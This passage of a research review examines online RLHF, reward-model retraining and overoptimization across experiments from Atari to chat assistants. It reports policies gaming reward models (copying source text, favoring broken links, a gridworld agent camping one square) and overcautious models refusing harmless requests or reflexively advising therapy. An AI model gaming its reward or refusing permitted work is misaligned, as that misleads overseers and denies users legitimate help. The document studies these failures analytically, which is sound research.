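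The timing of the labels probably matters as well. The synthetic labeler called two clips a tie if neither contained a point. An agent that had already learned to volley endlessly would produce almost only ties, so labels on its current play would teach the reward model very little. Online labels may have worked in Pong because they came while the agents still won some points by accident.

### Style and summaries, 2019

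In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In two summarization tasks, it had to summarize news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Labelers working through Scale AI saw four responses at a time and picked the best.

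In the online runs, the policy could not begin training episode $n$ until the team had

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\Big(1 - \big(1 - n/N\big)^2\Big)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before policy training, $N_r$ is the final number and $N$ is the total of 2 million episodes. Halfway through training, three quarters of the later labels were in. The team trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it, each time starting again from the pretrained language model and using all the labels so far. Setting $N_0 = N_r$ gives the offline case.

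Online labels made no difference to the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the offline model won 50 percent of comparisons with the online model for positive tone and 48 percent for description. More data did not clearly help either, as a model trained on 20,000 offline labels won only 52 and 53 percent of comparisons with one trained on 5,000.

This was true even though the policy had moved far from the starting model. The team set the KL penalty to allow a divergence of 10 nats for positive tone, which makes a typical continuation about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model. A large shift in the policy does not have to cause a large error in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need little data because a pretrained language model can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labeled examples.

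For summarization, labelers did prefer the online model. The table shows the share of articles or posts for which at least two of three labelers preferred the first option.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 online labels vs. 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| 60,000 online labels vs. 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 online labels vs. 15,000 online labels | 79% | 47% |
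| 60,000 online labels vs. human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| 60,000 online labels vs. the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences of the source vs. reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

Both models in the first row had the same number of labels, so label count cannot explain the difference. (For TL;DR, the paper's introduction gives 71 percent instead of 64.) But the evidence is noisy. On TL;DR, the model with 60,000 online labels lost to the one with 30,000 by almost as wide a margin as the latter beat the offline model. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with the reference summaries, the online model led by three points on CNN/Daily Mail and by almost nothing on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues say the three-point gap may be largely noise, and that repeating runs with human labelers was too expensive. The online advantage is plausible,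 particularly because it appears in both datasets, but this experiment does not measure its size well.

### Summarizers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues were worried by how lopsidedly their models' summaries beat human-written ones, so they looked at what the models were writing. The models were mostly copying. They copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with about 4 and 8 percent for the starting model. They chose what to copy and nearly always skipped opening words such as "hi" or "hello", but the starting model skipped those too.

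The team offers two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize information that did not appear in the text, but the instructions didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 accurate ones from the copying models, compared with 6 per dataset from the starting model. If this explanation is right, the labelers followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

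This does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers judged to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives a second explanation, which is that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

Off-distribution error cannot account for the copying, because the labelers judged summaries from the current policy throughout training. As copying spread, copied sentences made up a growing share of the labeled data. If the reward model had overrated them for lack of examples, the new labels would have lowered their scores. But the labelers kept choosing them, so the reward model met the labelers' standard but not the researchers', as one would expect if the labelers shared a blind spot.

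The agreement rates weakly suggest that labelers shared a shortcut on TL;DR. When choosing the best of four summaries, they agreed with each other 46 percent of the time but with the researchers only 38 percent. For positive tone, they agreed with each other 38 percent of the time and with the researchers 44 percent. Labelers would produce the TL;DR pattern if they shared a rule that the researchers didn't use. However, this is at most a hint, because the margins of error run up to five points and the paper's main text instead presents the 38 percent for tone and the 46 percent for TL;DR as agreement between researchers and labelers.

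The same blind spot makes the 64 percent win for online labels harder to interpret, because the labelers who judged that comparison followed the same instructions as those who supplied the training data. The online model may have won partly by fitting the shortcut better, but its summaries were probably also better, since Ziegler and colleagues report that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

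Online collection also made labeler mistakes harder to catch. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Scale AI checked its workers by mixing in benchmark questions on which trusted labelers agreed. The responses in those questions all came from the starting model, which rarely copied. As the policy changed, the benchmark questions became distinguishable from the real ones, so a worker could have passed every check and still selected copied summaries everywhere else.

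### Better-trained labelers, 2020

Several of the same researchers changed the procedure the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. This gave them time to check the labels. They also trained the labelers on practice comparisons, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On a subset of pairwise comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

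These labelers gave low ratings to simple copying baselines on TL;DR. In 2019, labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a TL;DR post to its reference summary 97 percent of the time. The evaluations are not identical, because Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Still, the reversal suggests that the earlier labelers were a large part of the problem.

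On CNN/Daily Mail, the better-trained labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The 2019 labelers' preference for copied news sentences may therefore have been partly sound, so TL;DR is the clearer example of labeler error.

Better labeling also doesn't fully explain the better summaries of 2020. The new models had up to 6.7 billion parameters, and their training started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. In 2019, starting from such a model had alone reduced whole-sentence copying on TL;DR from 71 to 6 percent.

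Careful labeling did not prevent overoptimization either. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies more and more strongly against one fixed reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

### Why fresh labels fixed one failure and reinforced the other

Labeling the policy's current behavior prevented endless volleys in Pong but rewarded copying in summarization. None of these experiments varied the task features one at a time, so any explanation of the difference is an interpretation.

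The most likely reason is how easily the labeler could see the error. The synthetic labeler in Pong read the score directly. A person judging summaries had to read up to 500 tokens of source text and four summaries, then notice what each had left out or got wrong, but could recognize a copied sentence at a glance. The case of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball supports this explanation. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the developers solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They did not rely on more labels of the same kind.

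Games can be hard for people to judge. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labelers, agents performed clearly worse in Pong and Breakout than with synthetic labels, even though the people were judging current play. The labelers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. This preference may have arisen because a 1.7-second clip often shows a hit but seldom a point. More human labels improved the results in Pong, so the labelers' focus on hits was not the only problem there. Some text is easy to judge, as in the style tasks, where a reader can tell at once whether a sentence is cheerful.

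The starting policy also affects what the reward model can learn from early labels. An untrained Atari agent almost never produces a winning shot, so those labels contain little information about winning shots. GPT-2 already wrote both cheerful and gloomy continuations, which would explain why 5,000 early labels were enough for positive tone. It also occasionally copied sentences, so the reward model could have learned to favor copying even from the offline labels.

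The policies also differed in how freely they could move away from their starting behavior. Ziegler and colleagues penalized KL divergence from the starting model, whereas the 2017 Atari agents had no such penalty and started with random play, which they had to abandon to succeed at all. Early labels would go out of date faster for the Atari agents, even with equally good labelers.

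## Chat assistants whose reward models were retrained on fresh human labels

In 2022 and 2023, companies published detailed accounts of RLHF for general chat assistants. Some retrained their reward models on new human labels as often as weekly. These pipelines are far larger than the early experiments and harder to interpret, because nobody knows the gold reward of an open-ended chat response and developers who want a better product change prompts, labelers and training methods along with the labels.

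### Anthropic's assistant, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Anthropic started with a language model it had fine-tuned to behave as if sample dialogues always preceded the conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate red-teaming sessions, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic collected this data in three stages.

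| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model choosing the best of (usually) 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, which Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

One of two findings that motivated the online stage concerned the reward model's calibration on the first two batches, meaning how well its predicted probabilities matched the crowdworkers' choices. The match was very good over the helpfulness data as a whole. But when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, the reward model's accuracy dropped as they raised the threshold.

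They gave three reasons for the drop: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Only the shortage of data is a case of off-distribution error. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, because they imply nearly even odds that either response is preferred. A later review, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), mentions only the data, attributing poor calibration at high rewards to training on the initial model's low-reward outputs. Isolating the effect of the data would require comparing accuracy on high-scoring pairs with the accuracy that their score differences predict.

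Bai and colleagues also tested the robustness of their reward models. They split the comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model while tracking the second model's scores. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

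Suppose the two models score a response at $g + c + e_1$ and $g + c + e_2$, where $g$ is the gold reward, $c$ is their shared error, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors specific to each half of the data. The scores differ by $e_1 - e_2$, so $c$ cancels out. This shared error includes labeler mistakes and any wrong extrapolation that both halves of the data lead to. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models might fail in correlated ways, so the check probably understates overoptimization. It also provides little evidence about the value of retraining on policy samples, since more labels from any source would shrink $e_1$.

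### What Anthropic's equal-size comparison isolates

Bai and colleagues believed that both problems came from a lack of data at high scores. They addressed this with iterated RLHF, pooling each new batch of comparisons with the existing data. They deployed several policies at once to keep the responses varied, because RLHF makes a policy's output more uniform.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the first two batches alone. But the online policies also had about 20 percent more data, a reward model that could process longer conversations, and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison using only helpfulness data. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the base batch and another on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three batches. They then trained a policy against each reward model with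 identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

This rules out the number of labels and the training settings as explanations, but several other differences remain:

- Only a third of the mixed data came from RLHF policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, which labels the starting model's better responses. A run with base and rejection-sampling data alone would have shown how much the RLHF samples added.
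- Each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's data, plus some that a language model had written, so the prompts differed too.
- The team expected that crowdworker quality had improved during the project, in which case the later labels were better as well as fresher.
- The comparison covers one pair of runs and a single retraining.

In the equal-data control described earlier, the same labelers would have judged new samples from the starting model, for the same prompts and in the same weeks. Without that control, the result supports only the broader claim that labels on a mixture of ordinary and better responses were more useful than the same number of labels on ordinary ones. Off-distribution error is a plausible reason, because a policy in training soon produces responses better than those in the base batch.

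Even after retraining, the reward model overrated the new policies. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the final online policies, and Bai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, and on that scale the reward model's scores during training predicted much higher ratings than the crowdworkers' choices produced.

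A large part of this gap arose because the training and test conversations differed. During training, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworker tests, the models under comparison wrote every turn. When the team scored the test conversations instead, the predictions moved closer to the crowdworkers' ratings but stayed too high. Some of the remaining gap may be error on responses that the policy began to produce only after the last labels were collected. Some may also come from adding up score differences. If one snapshot beats a second by two points, and the second beats a third by two, the first may still beat the third by fewer than four.

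The final reward model was also least accurate on the newest data. Its accuracy was 74 percent on the base batch, 70 percent on the rejection sampling batch and 67 percent on the online batch, although it had trained on all three. Bai and colleagues read this as a sign that better responses are harder to rank. They did not report the previous reward model's accuracy on the online batch, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the new labels restored.

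### Problems that more of the same labels would have left in place

Earlier in the project, many policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores lay in the upper tail of the labeled data, where a reward model has few examples to learn from. More red-teaming labels would not have corrected the problem, even though it looks like off-distribution error, because crowdworkers in those sessions picked the more harmful response. The conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and the data rarely showed a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so a flat refusal would have remained the least harmful answer available. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts, and they recommended asking crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

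When labeling for helpfulness, crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that did not work, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Retraining on such labels would preserve a reward for fake links. The equal-size comparison could not have exposed this problem, because crowdworkers also chose the winner of that comparison.

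### Llama 2, 2023

The following year, Meta ran a similar loop on a much larger scale for its open chat model, described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety on the pooled batches and public preference datasets.

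Before each new tuning round, Meta collected labels on the latest model's responses so that the reward model would not have to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Meta cited earlier research on this risk but did not test an old reward model on a new batch of labels. Reward model accuracy rose as Meta added each week's data, but each addition also increased the total number of labels, so the gain may not have come from the labels being newer.

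This process produced five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, Meta sampled many responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on it. After that, it added PPO. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Scores on the later prompts were lower, which suggests that they were harder.

V3 got worse at writing rhymes after training only on samples from V2. Meta reported solving the problem by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions, a change to the policy's training data rather than the reward model.

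As the model improved, annotators more often found the two responses they compared nearly equal. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81 percent of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 55 percent of pairs where they rated the difference negligible. Average accuracy on new batches would therefore have fallen even if the reward model judged every kind of pair as well as before.

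### How Meta checked Llama 2's reward

In one check, Meta had three annotators rate each response in a test set on a seven-point scale. Average reward rose with the rating, and Meta concluded that its reward models were well calibrated overall. However, this check measures the average reward at each rating, while overoptimization depends on the ratings of responses with very high reward. If 990 of 1,000 poor responses score 0 and ten score 5, the average for poor responses is only 0.05, but a policy trained to maximize reward will still learn to produce responses like those ten.

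Meta also compared its reward models with a more general one it had trained on public datasets and saw no divergence. It suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent divergence, but it did not test this with a run that had no updates. As in Anthropic's check with two halves of the data, agreement between reward models cannot rule out errors they share.

The size of the policy's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. The policy beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onward when Meta's own reward models judged the responses. The lead was smaller when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge, although the latest version still won more than 60 percent of comparisons. Human raters compared the largest finished model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. It won 36 percent and tied 31.5 percent, which is about 53 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. The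 human test used different prompts, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure overoptimization precisely. Meta published human win rates only for finished models, so they don't show whether the gap between reward and human opinion grew or shrank from V1 to V5.

Red-teaming gave some evidence about whether new failures became rarer. Experts attacking the 7-billion-parameter version at first found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that led to an unsafe response, and 0.45 after several rounds of attacks and refinement. But Meta used the results of these attacks in several parts of training, including fine-tuning, so better reward models may account for only some of the decline.

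### CharacterFlywheel, 2024 to 2025

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of updates at Meta to models that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight to users.

In each cycle, the team sampled conversations with recent models, and trained annotators picked the more engaging of two responses. The team then retrained the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far. The next chat model started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and went through supervised fine-tuning, direct training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning. The team used users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, to help select fine-tuning examples, but thought a model could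 exploit them too easily in reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues measured how well an existing reward model predicts labels in the next batch and how much retraining helps, which the two earlier accounts left out. Annotators produced static data by judging responses in recorded conversations and interactive data by chatting with the character themselves.

| New batch | Static data, before and after retraining | Interactive data, before and after retraining |
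|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57% → 72% | 50% → 64% |
| November 2024 | 56% → 73% | 51% → 63% |
| December 2024 | 62% → 74% | 55% → 67% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the existing reward models performed close to chance on the new interactive data. The jump in accuracy after retraining is what we would expect if the earlier errors occurred because the data was off-distribution. Accuracy before retraining was highest in December, but three batches are too few to establish a trend.

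Apart from the change of policy, the new batches came from more recent user conversations, and some of their responses came from prompts that told a model to rewrite an answer. Training on a new batch did little for accuracy on older ones, which Nie and colleagues take to mean that each batch has relatively distinct preference patterns. In a separate experiment, training on a subset of user conversations raised accuracy on unanimously labeled pairs from 67 to only 71 percent. The much larger jumps in the table could partly reflect cues specific to a batch, such as the style of a rewriting prompt. New labels on an older policy's responses would show whether the same jump occurs without a change of policy.

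### Reward, human judgment and live tests

Before the launch, Nie and colleagues used human raters and the reward model to compare each version with the previous one. Human raters also compared each version with GPT-4o.

| Version | Reward model win rate over previous version | Human win rate over previous version | Human win rate over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 53.6% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| V3 | 56.5% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
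| V4 | 57.4% | 50.2% | 39.6% |
| V5 | 57.6% | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| V6 | 56.2% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| V7 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 46.2% |

In all six cases, the reward model predicted a larger gain than human raters found. V4 won 57.4 percent of comparisons according to the reward model and almost exactly half according to people. Small live tests of V2, V3 and V4 showed gains, but some were within the margin of error.

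After the launch, the team randomly assigned users to the new or current version for a week. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. The reward model's win rates below cover two prompt sets, one from internal testing and one from real users. The live results are percentage changes with approximate 95 percent margins.

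| Version | Reward model win rate, internal prompts | Reward model win rate, user prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 |
| V10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 |
| V11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
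| V13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 |
| V15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 |

V12 gained reward and had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts, but in live tests its breadth did not change and its depth fell. Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but the table supports only six. Besides V12, V8 had a slight, statistically insignificant loss in breadth.

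They attribute V12's failure to overfitting, and say that reinforcement learning pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They conclude that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65 percent, and write that V13 to V15 respected this limit. But V14 exceeded it and had the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded it and was one of the most successful versions. Across all eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the live change is about 0.5 for breadth and 0.1 for depth, although eight points are too few for a reliable estimate. V12 stands out more for its low win rate on internal prompts, which may be a better warning sign, but a single failure isn't enough to confirm this.

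It is also unclear which kind of error V12 involved. The reward model learned to predict which response annotators would find more engaging, while the live tests measured what users did. Perhaps annotators would have disliked V12's responses and the reward model failed to predict this, as the off-distribution explanation implies. Or perhaps annotators would have liked them but users did not, in which case more labels from the same annotators would not have helped. A human comparison of V11 and V12 could have distinguished these cases, but the team had stopped making such comparisons once live tests were possible.

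The recovery after V12 is also ambiguous. Adversarial dynamics would probably have caused similar failures again, and none occurred in the next three versions. But the team had also become more cautious about high win rates and had changed its annotation guidelines and data. The later policies may have encountered fewer reward model errors because the reward model had improved or because they were optimized less strongly for high scores.

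### Which response patterns rose and fell

Nie and colleagues tracked many features of the responses, but they didn't track every feature for every version. The table gives the share of responses with each feature.

| Feature | First measured | Last measured | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request, internal prompts | 19.6% (V1) | 14.6% (V15) | Peak of 29.0% in V5 |
| Refusing a harmless request, user prompts | 48.8% (V9) | 20.4% (V15) | Low of 14.9% in V14 |
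| Violating the character's instructions | 26.6% (V2) | 5.8% (V8) | Rise from 17.9% to 22.2% in V5 |
| Long unformatted text | 12.2% (V5) | 0.9% (V14) | Rise from 1.3% to 6.8% in V13 |
| Lists | 3.9% (V2) | 13.2% (V15) | Low of 1.2% in V8 |
| Emoji | 27.8% (V1) | 16.7% (V12) | Low of 10.3% in V9 |
| Positive sentiment | 47.3% (V1) | 63.0% (V8) | Steady or rising |

Most of the undesirable features became less common, with setbacks that lasted a version or two. Nie and colleagues regard the process as self-correcting, but they also describe many targeted repairs. For example, some models answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model gave these English answers higher scores. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct this bias and added examples to the fine-tuning data. Failures on a difficult test set dropped from 75 to 1.5 percent. The new labels probably helped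 remove this exploit, but the fine-tuning examples could have produced much of the improvement on their own.

The team dealt with other failures mostly outside the reward model. Some responses repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and changes that included a penalty on long responses cut the rate of these loops by 58 percent. Stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" became 60 percent less common in live conversations after the team removed them from the training examples and prompts.

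The evidence on emoji is less certain. Nie and colleagues report that emoji use rose sharply around V11 and V12, with an overall change of 238.5 percent. But their figures for individual versions show emoji in only 16.7 percent of V12's responses, fewer than in V1. The 238.5 percent matches the rise in lists, from 3.9 to 13.2 percent, so they seem to have confused the two in the text.

A separate experiment shows that the reward model does not always cause a policy's growing habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not directly reward emoji use. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the policy's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

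### What can be learned without a gold reward

The live tests measure the effect of a whole update, and the updates included much more than new labels. V9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only model, about as much as V9's entire gain. In another test, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5 percent.

Fresh prompts also matter. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and one on prompts from earlier versions. The fresher prompts gave 1.6 percent more breadth and 10.6 percent more depth. This controlled experiment varied the freshness of the prompts used to train the policy, not of the labels used to train the reward model. An effect this large makes it harder to attribute gains to fresh labels when the prompts change too,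 as they did in Anthropic's equal-size comparison.

It is therefore hard to draw conclusions about fresh labels from a series of successful updates. Failures are more informative, because the only conclusion they have to support is that retraining was not enough. V12 came from a pipeline that regularly retrained its reward model, yet its reward rose without a rise in engagement. Anthropic's reward model still overestimated the online policies after weeks of new labels.

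Companies could use comparisons they already collect to check whether a policy has exploited its reward model. Meta generated responses for the next batch of labels with both the new Llama 2 policy and its predecessor, so annotators often compared the two on the same prompt. If the new policy had exploited the old reward model, that model's mistakes on these pairs should favor the new policy more often than its predecessor. Retraining should remove this imbalance if the new labels corrected the error. The test holds the prompts and labelers constant and needs no gold reward, although it would miss flaws that the labelers overlook. Meta did not report how often the reward model's mistakes favored each policy.

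## A four-round simulation with a known true reward

Unlike these companies, researchers who run a simulation can measure the gold reward because they define it. Wolf and colleagues extended Gao and colleagues' one-round design to four rounds and varied the parts of the loop separately. This makes it easier to tell whether an improvement came from newer labels, more labels or a restarted policy.

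### Models, data and training

The policy was a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Most reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. The gold reward model, which labeled all the comparisons and graded all the policies, was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, an open framework for simulating human feedback. Much of this setup follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), which studied a single round.

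AlpacaFarm divides its instructions into separate sets. Wolf and colleagues used one set to fine-tune the SFT policy, took 1,000 instructions from another for the comparisons, and trained the policies on a third. Every 300 training steps, they graded the policy on 2,000 instructions used for nothing else.

Each round trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.0001. At that weight, a divergence of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02 points, so the penalty hardly restrained the policy.

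Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. The configuration most useful for separating the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels ran with only four, because computing time was limited. All four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one Nvidia A100, and grading the results took another 18 hours.

### The loop and its three choices

Each round has the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of the 1,000 instructions.
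2. The gold model labels the pairs.
3. A new reward model trains on some or all of the comparisons collected so far, always from the same starting checkpoint.
4. The researchers turn the reward models trained so far into a single reward function.
5. A policy trains against that function from a chosen starting point.

In round 1 the latest policy is the SFT policy, so the four rounds include only three retrainings. Steps 3, 4 and 5 each involve a choice.

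| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest batch; all batches pooled; an equal sample from every batch, with the total held constant |
| Reward function | The latest reward model; the average score of all reward models; the lowest score from any of them; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The SFT policy; the previous round's final policy; an interpolation |

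The interpolation works on the policies' weights. If $\pi^{\text{init}}_{k-1}$ is the policy that started the previous round and $\pi_{k-1}$ is the policy that finished it, the next round starts from

$$\pi^{\text{init}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\pi^{\text{init}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, each round starts from the previous policy, and with $\eta = 0$, it restarts from the SFT policy. Values in between keep only some of what the policy has learned.

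### What changed over four rounds

Pooling all batches and restarting from the SFT policy gave the best results. With these choices, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. Most configurations gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

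The improvement was largest far from the starting policy. In round 1, the gold reward fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. In round 4, it stayed positive even at high divergence for all three ways of choosing the data, as long as training had restarted from the SFT policy.

Each round restarts the policy from the same point and trains it for the same number of steps, so any systematic difference between rounds must come from the reward function. The lasting rise in gold reward is therefore better explained by off-distribution error than by the strong form of adversarial dynamics.

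The results are less informative about whether the remaining exploits were old or new, because Wolf and colleagues report scores but don't describe the kinds of response that earned them. A reward model with one persistent flaw could produce the same curves as one with a different small flaw each round.

The flattening after round 3 is also hard to interpret. Pooling doubles the number of comparisons in round 2 but increases it by only half in round 3 and a third in round 4, so the gains from added data should shrink even if the reward model could still learn much more. A fourth retraining on a much larger batch would show whether the loop had reached a limit or was just getting too little new data.

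Wolf and colleagues produced the curves by grouping the measurements from all seeds by KL divergence and averaging within each group. Only runs that moved far from the start contribute to the averages at high divergence, so the far end of each curve may not reflect typical runs.

Other simulations with a known true reward have found less steady progress. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a gridworld, a simple environment of squares, where an agent should visit every square with tomatoes. Under online RLHF, the agent's true reward dropped after new preferences arrived, then rose in later rounds. After 1,800 preferences, the reward model had seen many pairs in which the better path visited tomato squares more often, and the agent trained on it stayed on a single tomato square. The drops resemble round 2 of the three-answer example, where correcting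 one exploit led the policy to a worse one.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

An average can hide errors on the few responses with very high scores, as it could in Meta's check of its Llama 2 reward models. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

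They first rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A reward model whose scores differ from the gold scores only by a constant and a positive factor then counts as identical, which is reasonable because it ranks all policies the same way. For $n$ responses with rescaled reward model scores $a_i$ and gold scores $b_i$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(b_i,b_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i,b_j).$$

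The function $k$ measures how close two scores are. Wolf and colleagues chose the squared exponential kernel, which equals 1 for identical scores and falls toward 0 as the difference between scores grows. The first two terms give the average closeness within each set, and the last term subtracts the average closeness between the sets. If both sets have the same distribution, scores are on average as close between the sets as within them, and the estimate is about zero.

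The mismatch, measured by MMD, shrank and then grew again within each round. It began to grow when the policy's output resembled the labeled responses. This makes sense for later rounds, because a policy that restarts from the SFT policy first moves toward the latest samples and then past them. It fits round 1 less well, because the labeled responses in that round came from the starting policy, so the policy could only move away from them.

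The renewed rise suggests that retraining moves the region where the reward model is reliable without making it reliable everywhere. But MMD is an indirect measure of reliability because it ignores which response received which score. If the gold scores are spread symmetrically around their average, a reward model that ranks the responses in reverse order can have an MMD of about zero. Rescaling also removes any difference in average score between the two sets, so MMD can be about zero even if the reward model overrates all of the policy's responses by the same amount.

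Reward models trained only on the latest batch had a consistently low MMD in round 4, yet the policies trained against them earned less gold reward than those trained against the pooled reward models. Although a rising MMD is a sign of trouble, a low MMD doesn't establish that the reward model would pick the better of two responses.

### Newer labels and more labels

Comparing the three ways of choosing the data can separate the effects of source, coverage and volume. All runs in the table restart from the SFT policy and use the latest reward model.

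| Reward model's training data | Comparisons | Source of the responses | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | SFT policy | Negative beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4, latest batch | 1,000 | Third-round policy | Positive at high divergence |
| Round 4, equal sample | 1,000 | SFT policy and three later policies | Slightly better than the latest batch |
| Round 4, all batches | 4,000 | SFT policy and three later policies | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

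The first two rows are close to an ideal test of off-distribution error. Both reward models start from the same checkpoint, train on 1,000 comparisons from the same labeler and guide a policy that starts from the same point. The prompts are also the same in every round. Only the policy that wrote the responses differs, and the reward model trained on the later policy's responses no longer leads to the collapse. The improvement also appears at high divergence, where the latest samples came from, as we would expect. However, this is the configuration with only four seeds.

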